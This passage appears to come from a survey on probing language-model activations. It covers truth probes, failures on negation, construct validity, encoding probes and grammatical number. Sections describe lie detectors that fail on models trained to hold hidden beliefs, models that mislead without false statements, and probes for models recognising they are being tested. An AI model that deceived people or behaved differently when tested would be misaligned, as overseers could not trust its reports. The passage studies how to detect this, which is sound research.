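The direct approach is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell did this in 2023 with OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as animals and inventions, including "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). The probe had three hidden layers and produced a number between 0 and 1 for each statement. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes this method and repeats it on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, with an added set of statements about capital cities. In that version, accuracy on the unseen topic ranged from 69% to 97%.

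This approach needs labels, so it works only for statements whose truth people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method without labels, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one.

The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activation for each version. These activations differ in an uninteresting way, because they end in different words. To hide that difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

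loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe trained on that term alone could output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. The second term is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and almost zero for 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 or 1 regardless of the model's confidence, so the outputs can't be read as measures of that confidence.

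Across five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' probe, trained without labels, was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but their probe's accuracy on it stayed above 80%. This is good evidence that the probe was not just reading the answer the model was about to give, but it does not show which other property the probe had found.

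### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested the labelled method by negating some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers they tried.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

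Most of the probes trained without negations did worse than chance on negated statements. A probe that ignored "not" would give the same answer for both sentences about the earth's orbit, and should have scored about 18% on the negated facts. The real probes scored between that and chance. For the last column, the researchers also trained the probes on negated statements from the other topic and on the original versions of the test statements, but this helped surprisingly little. The probes had apparently learned a property that matches truth in simple positive sentences but often doesn't in negated ones.

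The label-free method failed in a different way, by producing a probe that detected negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. Its loss was low, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the scoring rule makes 50% the minimum. At the last layer, it gave positive sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Detecting negation satisfies the consistency condition perfectly, since exactly one sentence in each pair contains a "not". Subtracting each group's average activation was meant to prevent this, but it doesn't remove every difference between the groups, and the probe had a hidden layer that may have helped it use those that remain.

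Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency condition by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. If h is the value of that feature (1 for yes, 0 for no), the probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss whether h marks the right answer or an even number of letters in the question.

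The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be linear. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test this, mainly on the language model Chinchilla 70B. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. Many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search now distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not. Two simpler label-free methods also detected the added word. Plots of the activations still showed a division between positive and negative reviews, but the division by added word was more prominent.

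In another version, the prompt stated what someone called Alice thought of each review, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made her opinion a good guide to how the text would continue. The result still matters to anyone hoping to read a model's own view, since a model trained on human writing has to keep track of what many different people think.

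### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark responded to the complaint about negation by choosing training data more carefully. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), they wrote sets of simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and a negated version of each set. They probed LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They suggest that a feature such as close association may interfere with truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" and against it in "Beijing is not in China". An idealised calculation shows what this does to a probe. Suppose truth adds a vector u to the activation of a true statement and −u to that of a false one, and close association adds v or −v in the same way. Marks and Tegmark's preferred probe takes the average activation of the true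 statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

- Positive statements only: (u + v) − (−u − v) = 2(u + v)
- Negated statements only: (u − v) − (−u + v) = 2(u − v)
- Equal numbers of both: u − (−u) = 2u

Either set alone gives a direction that mixes truth with association, but using both cancels the association. If the truth direction u and the association direction v are perpendicular and equally long, the two mixed directions are also perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark saw roughly this for cities and negated cities in one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model.

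Training probes on opposites improved their accuracy on other datasets. On the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its counterpart with "smaller") were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. This test changed both the topic and the form of the sentence between training and testing, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had changed only the topic.

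Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting how probable the text was. Truth and probability correlate at 0.85 among the statements about cities but at −0.63 among the negated ones, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements where truth and probability were negatively correlated. This is strong evidence that the truth probes weren't just detecting plausible text.

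Interventions were less helpful in answering this question. Adding the truth direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words made the 13-billion-parameter model rate them as true, closing 85% of the gap between false and true statements. But a direction derived from likely and unlikely text also closed 70% of the gap. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the statements about Spanish words, so either direction could have a similar effect on the model.

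Marks and Tegmark used only simple and uncontroversial statements. They acknowledge that their results can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", two of the alternatives Levinstein and Herrmann had listed.

### Truth probes on newer models

Chat models raise a further difficulty, because they can speak as characters who believe false things. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to be characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked them questions that the character would get wrong. They also asked the same models these questions as ordinary assistants, and kept only the questions that the assistant got right. An answer counted as false if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. The researchers then tested eight probes from earlier work on the answers.

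Most of the probes did well at first. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which truth goes against another property:

- The prompt contains wrong answers and rewards them, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one.
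- The prompt describes a character who privately believes the falsehood.
- Only the wrong answer follows an instruction. For "What is 7 + 6?", with the answer to go in square brackets, the model's answer is either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table gives the AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value far below 0.5 means the probe consistently ranks false answers above true ones.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | False answer likelier | Character believes it | True answer breaks instruction |
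|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, half of them negated | .899 | .885 | 1.000 | .791 | .105 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | .862 | .438 | .399 | .747 | .170 |
| The model's reply when asked "Did you lie?" | .901 | .328 | 1.000 | .993 | .141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | .906 | .901 | .639 | 1.000 | .032 |
| The researchers' new data | .980 | .976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

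The probe in the first row was trained on data like Marks and Tegmark's, adapted to chat. Including negated statements made the probe less sensitive to how likely an answer was, but it still ranked "[11]" above "(13)". A model that answers truthfully in ordinary conversation is also following instructions, so the training data did not separate truthfulness from instruction-following.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with added examples in which the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because with these examples truth and obedience no longer coincided in the training data. Its score of .976 with characters is better evidence that it reads truth, because it never trained on flat-earthers or medieval physicians.

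Arguably, a probe that follows the character hasn't failed, because it is correctly reading what the character takes to be true. The tests show that several probes with nearly the same score on the original data were reading different things, but they don't settle which of these readings should be called "belief".

A probe's performance on models told to lie may also be a poor guide to its performance on models that lie without being told to. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models, the largest with a trillion parameters. When the models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, both activation probes did much worse. A detector that read the models' written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden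 beliefs. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, which even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss.

Probes still do worse when a question is negated, though researchers now understand one reason why. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and trained a linear probe on the last layer, just before the model replied. The probe's AUC was 0.815, but it fell to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. Similar changes lowered the AUC to 0.504 on questions about whether one statement follows from another and to 0.480 on questions about whether a response is safe.

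The last layer prepares the model's next word, and with the meanings reversed, a good answer called for "No" instead of "Yes". The probe seems to have read partly the judgment and partly the word. Consistent with this, its score fell most where the models handled the reversed meanings properly.

To separate the two, Jang and colleagues gave the model the same input under different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. The judgment should be the same in both, so what remains should reflect how the model has to express it. They collected the directions that recurred in these differences, typically about eight, as the columns of a matrix E, and removed them from the probe's weights w:

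w′ = w − EEᵀw

The AUCs on the negated questions rose to 0.802, 0.827 and 0.891, about as high as those of probes trained directly on those questions. Removing a random set of the same number of directions didn't help. The improvement required using some negated questions, however. For the question about correctness, for example, E came partly from negated questions about the other two judgments.

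### Borrowing from psychological testing

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with questionnaires. They can't check an anxiety questionnaire against anxiety itself, so they collect several kinds of evidence for its construct validity, meaning that it really measures anxiety. Scores should agree with other signs of anxiety (convergent evidence). Among people who are equally anxious, scores should also not depend on something related, such as depression (discriminant evidence). Some correlation between anxiety and depression scores is acceptable, since the two conditions may well occur together.

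Klein applies this to probes. The property a probe should read is the target, T, and a related property that it should ignore is the nuisance, N. The main measure comes from editing a text so that only the nuisance changes:

nuisance sensitivity = average change in the score after the edit ÷ average difference in score between the two target classes

Sensitivity is positive if the score moves towards the class that went with the new nuisance value in training. In the restaurant example, changing the food moves the second probe's score by 0.5, and the average scores for good and bad service differ by 1, so its sensitivity is 0.5, while the first probe's is 0.

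Klein tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings, using 70 linear probes of standard types across seven layers for each model and setting. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. The table compares only probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
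|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | .54–.83 | .25–.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | .09–.42 | .11–.33 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | .03–.12 | .02–.11 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "I" | .11–.22 | .06–.25 |

Rewriting what a restaurant review says about the food could move a probe's "service" score most of the way to the other class. Some probes were several times more sensitive to such edits than others that were equally accurate. Accuracy didn't show which probes were better, because its correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings. Convergent evidence didn't help to choose between them either, because every leading probe in the restaurant setting responded fully when an edit changed the opinion of the service.

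The two rows on product reviews suggest that the sensitivity comes mainly from a correlation in the probes' own training data rather than an association the language model had learned. Words such as "not" are ordinarily about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while "I" and "my" are equally common in both. Yet when Klein's training sample tied each kind of word to sentiment equally closely, the probes became more sensitive to the first-person words. When the sample had no such correlation, the average effect mostly disappeared.

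The restaurant setting was a partial exception. Even after balanced training, editing what a review said about the food typically moved the Qwen probes' scores by a quarter of the gap between the classes, raising some reviews' scores and lowering others. Klein found that the directions for service and food in the activations partly align, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one is likely to pick up some of the other.

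Researchers can reduce the problem without making any edits. Klein selected probes by their AUC on only the development texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews with good service and bad food. For the restaurant reviews and Qwen, this lowered sensitivity from .69 to .54. Adding candidate probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance's direction lowered it to .34, and AUC fell by only .007. However, this selection test can miss a probe that partly reads the nuisance. The imaginary probe T + 0.5N would get a perfect AUC, because it scores good service with bad food (1) above bad service with good food (0.5).

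These results depend on each edit changing only one thing. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models then checked all the edits, accepting 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the food edits. The two models often disagreed, and the exact sensitivities in the restaurant setting depend on which edits are counted, although the ranking of the probes hardly changes. Replacing neutral words with synonyms changed the scores very little, so the probes weren't reacting to just any change in the text.

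### How much of a score belongs to the model

A probe's direction also depends on the prompts used to find it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes by averaging activations over prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average over prompts that look like normal use. To vary the wording, Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks the same.

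Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, so they overlapped somewhat, but most of each direction was specific to its pair of wordings.

Researchers had already used such probes to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, but the answer depended on the pair of wordings used. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score was 0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had reached opposite conclusions, and both results fall within this range.

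Noël's analysis uses generalizability theory, another tool from psychological testing, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Only 0.8% of the variation came from differences between the models themselves. Much more came from the models responding differently to different wordings. For a design like this one, the reliability of a comparison between models is

V_m / (V_m + V_mw/n_w + V_mi/n_i + V_e/(n_w n_i))

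where V_m is the variance between models, V_mw and V_mi are the variances from models reacting differently to wordings and to test items, V_e is what remains, and n_w and n_i are the numbers of wordings and items. More items shrink only the terms divided by n_i. Because V_mw is large, reliability with one wording starts at 0.018 and can never exceed 0.021, however many items there are. With enough wordings it approaches 0.54.

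The 0.8% comes from four fairly small models, and a more varied set would give a larger share. Noël doesn't claim that models fail to represent that they are being tested. The test items were also a problem, because the "testing" items were artificial multiple-choice questions and the "normal use" items were real user requests, so the two groups looked different on the surface. A direction that carried no information about testing still achieved a substantial part of the published scores.

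### More than one place to look

Even with good training data, there may be no single direction that deserves to be called the property's own. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, look for a subspace, a set of directions that together carry a property, and judge it by four measures. Two concern the property itself:

- **Retention:** how accurately a probe predicts the property from inside the subspace.
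- **Leakage:** how accurately a probe predicts it from everything outside the subspace.

The other two concern a second property, such as profession when the first is gender:

- **Purity:** how badly a probe does at predicting the second property from inside the subspace.
- **Interference:** how badly it does at predicting the second property once the subspace is gone.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. An ordinary probing experiment measures only retention.

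The researchers compared ways of finding such subspaces in BERT's activations for short biographies. One used the weights of an ordinary linear probe. Another, an erasure method called LEACE, used the covariance between the activations and the labels. Both subspaces retained everything a linear probe could read about gender from the full activation. Removing the LEACE subspace left almost none of this information, while removing the ordinary probe's subspace left much of it. Information can remain outside a probe's subspace when the activation holds it in more than one place, as in the earlier example of (z, z), where either entry is enough to read the property.

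A claim about how a model arranges genders or professions in space may therefore hold for one subspace but not for another that predicts the labels just as well. Some properties may also be hard to confine to a subspace. In HuBERT, a speech model, the researchers found compact subspaces for speech sounds that carried little information about the speaker, but no method they tried could confine speaker information in a way that held for new voices.

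### What tests can rule out

Three kinds of test can separate a property from its correlates. In the first, a partial-input baseline, the researcher tries to predict the labels from part of the input that shouldn't be enough, such as the system prompt in the study of characters. If this works, the dataset can't show that a probe reads the intended property. But the baseline result doesn't show that the probe used the shortcut, and it covers only the part of the input the researcher thought to test.

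Matched pairs, such as Klein's edits, change one property and hold the correlated one fixed. They give the most direct evidence, but only where such an edit is possible. Making a true statement false, for example, usually changes its probability and popularity too.

Shifted data, which the test for strong decodability also uses, weaken or reverse the usual correlation. Accuracy can fall on such data even if the probe reads the property, because the model may not have computed the answer for the new inputs. Jang and colleagues checked for this by training a new probe on the changed questions. It scored 0.805, so the information was still there and the original probe had failed to detect it.

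Each test rules out only the alternative explanations it was designed to check. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' special tests, yet its AUC on answers after the same character prompt was 0.171. A factor that the tests didn't rule out made its scores misleading, and the researchers don't know what it was.

Part of the difficulty is that, for any finite set of test statements, infinitely many properties match truth on every statement in the set but differ from it elsewhere. Most of these properties are too contrived for a linear probe to have found by accident. The plausible ones are few enough to test one by one, and we can place some trust in a probe that passes many of these tests.

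A probe that seems to read truth may instead read what the labelers believe is true, and no test with labels can rule this out, because the labelers' beliefs match every label by definition. Researchers can separate truth from popular belief by testing common misconceptions, but to separate it from expert opinion they would need statements on which they know the experts are wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann cite a statement from Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If the statement is labeled "true", a probe for textbook opinion matches the label, but a probe for truth may not.

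In some subjects, researchers could test whether a probe reads truth or what people believe by recording its output before anyone knows the answer. For example, they could run the probe on a model's activations for arithmetic problems that nobody has worked out, and then do the sums. If the probe did well, its accuracy could not have come from reading what people already believed, at least about arithmetic.

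## Choosing a probe for the question asked

No experiment can rule out every correlate of a property, so researchers have to decide beforehand which claim they want to support. Ivanova and colleagues argue that this decision should determine the probe's direction (whether it predicts the property from the activations or the activations from the property) and its expressive power (the range of functions it can learn). They object that Pareto probing, which weighs accuracy against complexity, ignores how much researchers' goals differ.

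### Direction and expressive power

A researcher who asks only whether activations contain information about a property can train as powerful a probe as the data allow to predict the property from them. Neuroscientists take this approach when they predict a clinical disorder from brain scans, since the prediction can be useful even if the method doesn't imitate anything the brain does. If the question is whether later layers could easily use the property, the researcher needs a probe that computes in the same way as those layers.

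When researchers ask how a network arranges a property, their choice of probe determines which hypothesis they test. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a flat boundary separates the classes. Ivanova and colleagues consider a simple probe's success more interesting for this kind of question, because a highly nonlinear network could have arranged the property in a more complicated way. Later experiments by Kutluozen and colleagues weaken this argument, since linear probes also did well on wide untrained networks.

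Neuroscientists justify linear probes by arguing that they imitate the next stage of processing. This argument is weaker for language models because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain that the last layer of a classifier is an exception because the output step is linear, so training has to make the classes linearly separable in that layer. Training doesn't require this of earlier layers.

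Some researchers conclude that a probe should copy the architecture of the model it examines. Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case, a captioning system in which engineers freeze an image network and train a language model to describe pictures from the network's activations. The language model fits the definition of a probe, but the image network cannot write captions itself.

Tests that need no training avoid the choice of a probe family. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, call them indicator tasks. They used a linear method to erase gender from BERT's activations for words such as "engineer" and "lipstick". A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, no better than guessing. But their indicator task, which measured the correlation between a word's original leaning and the leanings of its 100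 nearest neighbours, showed only a small drop, from 0.638 to 0.601.

The probe was almost certain to fail, because the erasure method was designed to defeat linear probes. The words' nearest neighbours are better evidence of what remained. But they would be a poor test for a property confined to one direction, which may hardly affect which words are close together.

### Reading a property and changing it

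Researchers often reuse a probe's direction to steer a model, but this can work badly. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is an unrelated quantity. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels n and leaves s. But the average difference between true and false statements is (2, 0), so to make a false statement's activation look like a true one's, we should add 2 to the first entry and leave the second unchanged. Moving along (1, −1) also changes the second entry, which is n.

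Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. With a small λ, the formula corrects for that variation, as (1, −1) does in the example. With a very large λ, it gives the direction of Δμ itself.

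To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each edit so that all the edits disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They calculated their directions from a formula, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes trained in the usual way. It is still a good reason to try Δμ before concluding from a failed steering experiment that a model doesn't use a property.

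### Predicting activations from properties

Scores from ordinary probes are hard to compare across tasks. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of wav2vec2, a network trained on recorded speech. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks have different numbers of labels and aren't equally difficult, so the higher score doesn't mean that the speaker has more influence on the activations.

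They therefore reversed the direction with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the activation from several sets of features at once, including the speaker's identity, the likely speech sounds and acoustic measurements such as pitch. Its score, U, is the share of the activations' variance that the regression does not explain, which is 1 minus the reverse R² that Kutluozen and colleagues used.

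To measure what a set of features A contributes, they remove it, fit the regression again and see how much U rises:

contribution of A = U(all sets except A) − U(all sets)

An encoding probe, which predicts activations from properties, can separate correlated properties. Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 for half the words and −1 for the rest, and a word's grammatical category matches it 90% of the time. An ordinary probe then predicts the category with 90% accuracy, and the category alone explains 64% of the activation's variance, the square of their correlation of 0.8. But if the regression also includes the word's identity, removing the category leaves the unexplained share of the variance at 0, while removing the word's identity raises it to 0.36. Conditional probing would also show that the activation adds nothing about the category once the word is known, but an encoding probe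 can compare many properties on one scale.

Shen and colleagues compared the original wav2vec2 with two versions trained further, one to recognize speech and the other to identify speakers. In the original and the speech-recognition version, acoustics and speech sounds each contributed more than the speaker's identity. In the last four layers of the speaker-identification version, U was close to 1 when the speaker's identity was left out, and leaving out the acoustic or phonetic features made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers at well above the baseline, even though speech sounds accounted for very little of the representation.

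In BERT and the speech models, word vectors contributed more than syntactic features, but removing the syntactic features raised U even when the word vectors remained. Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntax beyond what the words explain. However, their syntactic features include the word's position in the sentence, which weakens the evidence about grammar. BERT adds position directly to its input, so some of the syntactic features' contribution may come from that.

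The size of a contribution also depends on how many numbers describe each set of features, and Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking the sets. A property that makes a small contribution can still be important. For example, grammatical number could take up one direction out of hundreds and explain almost none of the variance, but still determine the form of every verb.

### Where in the network to look

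Many researchers train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose the layer and measure the probe's accuracy on the same data, the reported accuracy is too high, though the error can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared this practice with choosing the layer on separate data and found that it inflated accuracy by an average of 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task.

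Using a layer near the middle takes less computation than comparing several layers. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, about 44% of the way through each model. When they later tested ten depths, the chosen layer's AUC, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in every model.

Another option is to join the activations from all layers into one long vector. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) did this to predict whether a model needed an outside tool to answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the joined vector gave an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.912 for the middle layer and 0.908 for the last. This method is useful when the only goal is the best prediction. But no layer of the model takes such a vector as input, so the probe is a poor guide to what information the model itself could use.

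Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tried to predict where a probe would succeed without training any probes. They studied two models that reason in writing about how to move through a grid, and looked for information about the direction of the next move. They listed several hundred tokens related to directions, then measured how strongly each activation pointed towards producing those tokens. They call this measure loudness:

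loudness = log Σ softmax(W J h)

Here h is the activation, J is an estimate, averaged over many inputs, of how changes at that layer affect the final layer, and W is the model's output weights. The softmax gives a probability for every token, and the sum covers only the listed tokens.

For GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes at the loudest layer, layer 15, predicted the next move with 80.0% accuracy, compared with 81.8% at the best layer and 25% by chance. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loudest layer was the best or tied for best. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the loudest layer doesn't clearly improve on choosing the middle one.

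Loudness was more useful for choosing which words of the reasoning to probe. In GPT-OSS-20B, probes were 12 to 16 points more accurate at the loudest positions than at random ones, at every layer tested. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers excluded the direction words and their neighbours, so the rise didn't come only from places where the model had written a word like "left". The evidence covers only one kind of information, since probes for the grid's layout did poorly everywhere.

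Harding distinguishes probes that locate information from probes that stand in for the downstream part of the model. A probe used to locate information need not extract it the way the model does. If a small linear probe succeeds only at a few neighbouring layers, those layers are a sensible place to intervene, even if the model extracts the property nonlinearly there. A more powerful probe might succeed at almost every layer, which wouldn't help in choosing where to intervene.

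A probe used as a proxy for the downstream part of a network must resemble that part. Harding uses this to explain why control tasks are useful: the downstream part presumably doesn't interpret activations by memorising a label for each word, so a probe that can do so is a poor proxy. The location a probe suggests is still only a guess, as the amnesic probing experiments showed with layer 3 of BERT.

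### A design for each view

| View | Question asked | Probe allowed | Baseline needed | Follow-up test | Strongest conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Can someone get this information out of the activations? | Any probe the user can afford to train and run | The same probe on the words alone and on an untrained network | Conditional probing; probing with noise | Probes of this kind can extract the information, and more easily than from the baseline |
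| Agent | Does the model have this knowledge or competence? | One with high selectivity or a short description length, left unchanged for new cases | A control task; context-free word vectors | Consistency tests; new words, topics and sentence forms | The model's competence is systematic over the range of cases tested |
| Use | Does the network use this information for this task? | Plausible proxies for the downstream part, linear or not | Random edits of the same size; probes for other properties | Erasure, patching or correction | The network uses the information at this layer for this task, and misrepresents the property where correcting it repairs an error |

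An encoding probe can help with any of the questions in the table. It can show that a readable property explains little of the variation in the activations, or that another property accounts for its readability.

The conclusions aren't steps on a ladder, either, since a network may use a property in one narrow task without any systematic competence.

### Grammatical number in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) began with a task that BERT could only do by using the subject's number. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to the form that agreed with the subject. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", for example, the correct form is "goes" rather than "go". Earlier work had shown that BERT does well on these sentences, so it had to be using number somehow.

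They then trained linear probes on BERT's input vectors and on each of its 12 layers. For nouns and visible verbs, the probes removed nearly all the uncertainty about number at every layer. The input vector for a hidden verb contained no information about its number, because the same marker replaces singular and plural verbs. By the middle layers, the probes could predict a hidden verb's number almost perfectly too.

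On the store view, the experiment could stop here, having shown that linear probes can extract number from BERT. The noun result is less impressive than it looks, because "boys" is plural in any sentence and its input vector already encodes that. The result for hidden verbs is better evidence that BERT's processing adds something, since the number must have come from the rest of the sentence.

To find out what BERT used, Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number by repeated projection, one layer at a time, from either the subject noun or the masked verb's position. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form fell.

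| Layer | Number erased from the subject noun | Number erased from the hidden verb's position |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions cost 6 and 3 points at the input and at most 1 point elsewhere.

A plain linear probe reads the subject's number equally well at layers 3 and 12, so it would have supported the same claim about both. But erasing number from the noun lowered performance by 29 points at layer 3 and had no effect at layer 12. By then, the information BERT needed for the verb had already been copied from the noun to other positions. The lack of effect applies only to this task, and BERT might still use the noun's number at layer 12 for something else, such as predicting the noun itself.

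A plain probe could also have led researchers to miss that BERT relies on different directions for number in nouns and verbs. One linear probe, trained on nouns and verbs together, read number from both, which might suggest a single code. But when Lasri and colleagues erased the verb directions from the subject noun, or the noun directions from the hidden verb's position, it did no harm. This cross-test is a more demanding control than erasing random directions, because the erased directions do carry number for other words. If projection damaged BERT merely by removing directions that look important, it should have done damage here too.

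The researchers then tested how number gets from the noun to the verb. Words in BERT exchange information through attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mixture of the others. When the researchers stopped the hidden verb's position from attending to the subject over several layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most. When they stopped every position from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points. Most of the information therefore travels through other words. This may be why erasing number from either the noun's or the verb's position at layer 8 had so little effect, since the rest of the sentence could still supply it.

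### Competence, and later models

On the agent view, showing that BERT has a systematic grasp of agreement would require new nouns, rare verbs and sentences in which other words differ in number from the subject. Lasri and colleagues did not set out to show this. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses suitable pairs, such as "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars", where only the subject's number changes. As a baseline, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) bases the control label on the last word before the verb, regardless of the real subject. A probe can score well on those labels by recognising that word.

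A probe can correctly read a subject as plural without showing that the model fails to apply this to an unlikely verb. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied Pythia-70M, a small language model that usually gets common verbs right. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gave the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the right form "shoot" a probability of 0.00005.

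Interventions on newer models support the claim that language models use grammatical number. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examined six models, from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Schiffman looked for directions along which the activations varied and to which the choice between plural verbs ("are" or "were") and singular verbs ("is" or "was") was sensitive, whereas a probe starts from number labels. A single direction was enough in each model. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the models prefer the wrong verb form, even in open-ended writing. This is compatible with the separate noun and verb directions in BERT, because Schiffman measured activations at the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to choose a verb.

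Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to break Pythia-70M's activations into features. Not all of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb when changed, so a probe could use features that don't affect agreement. Removing a plural feature made verbs singular more easily than adding it made them plural, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. The researchers report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

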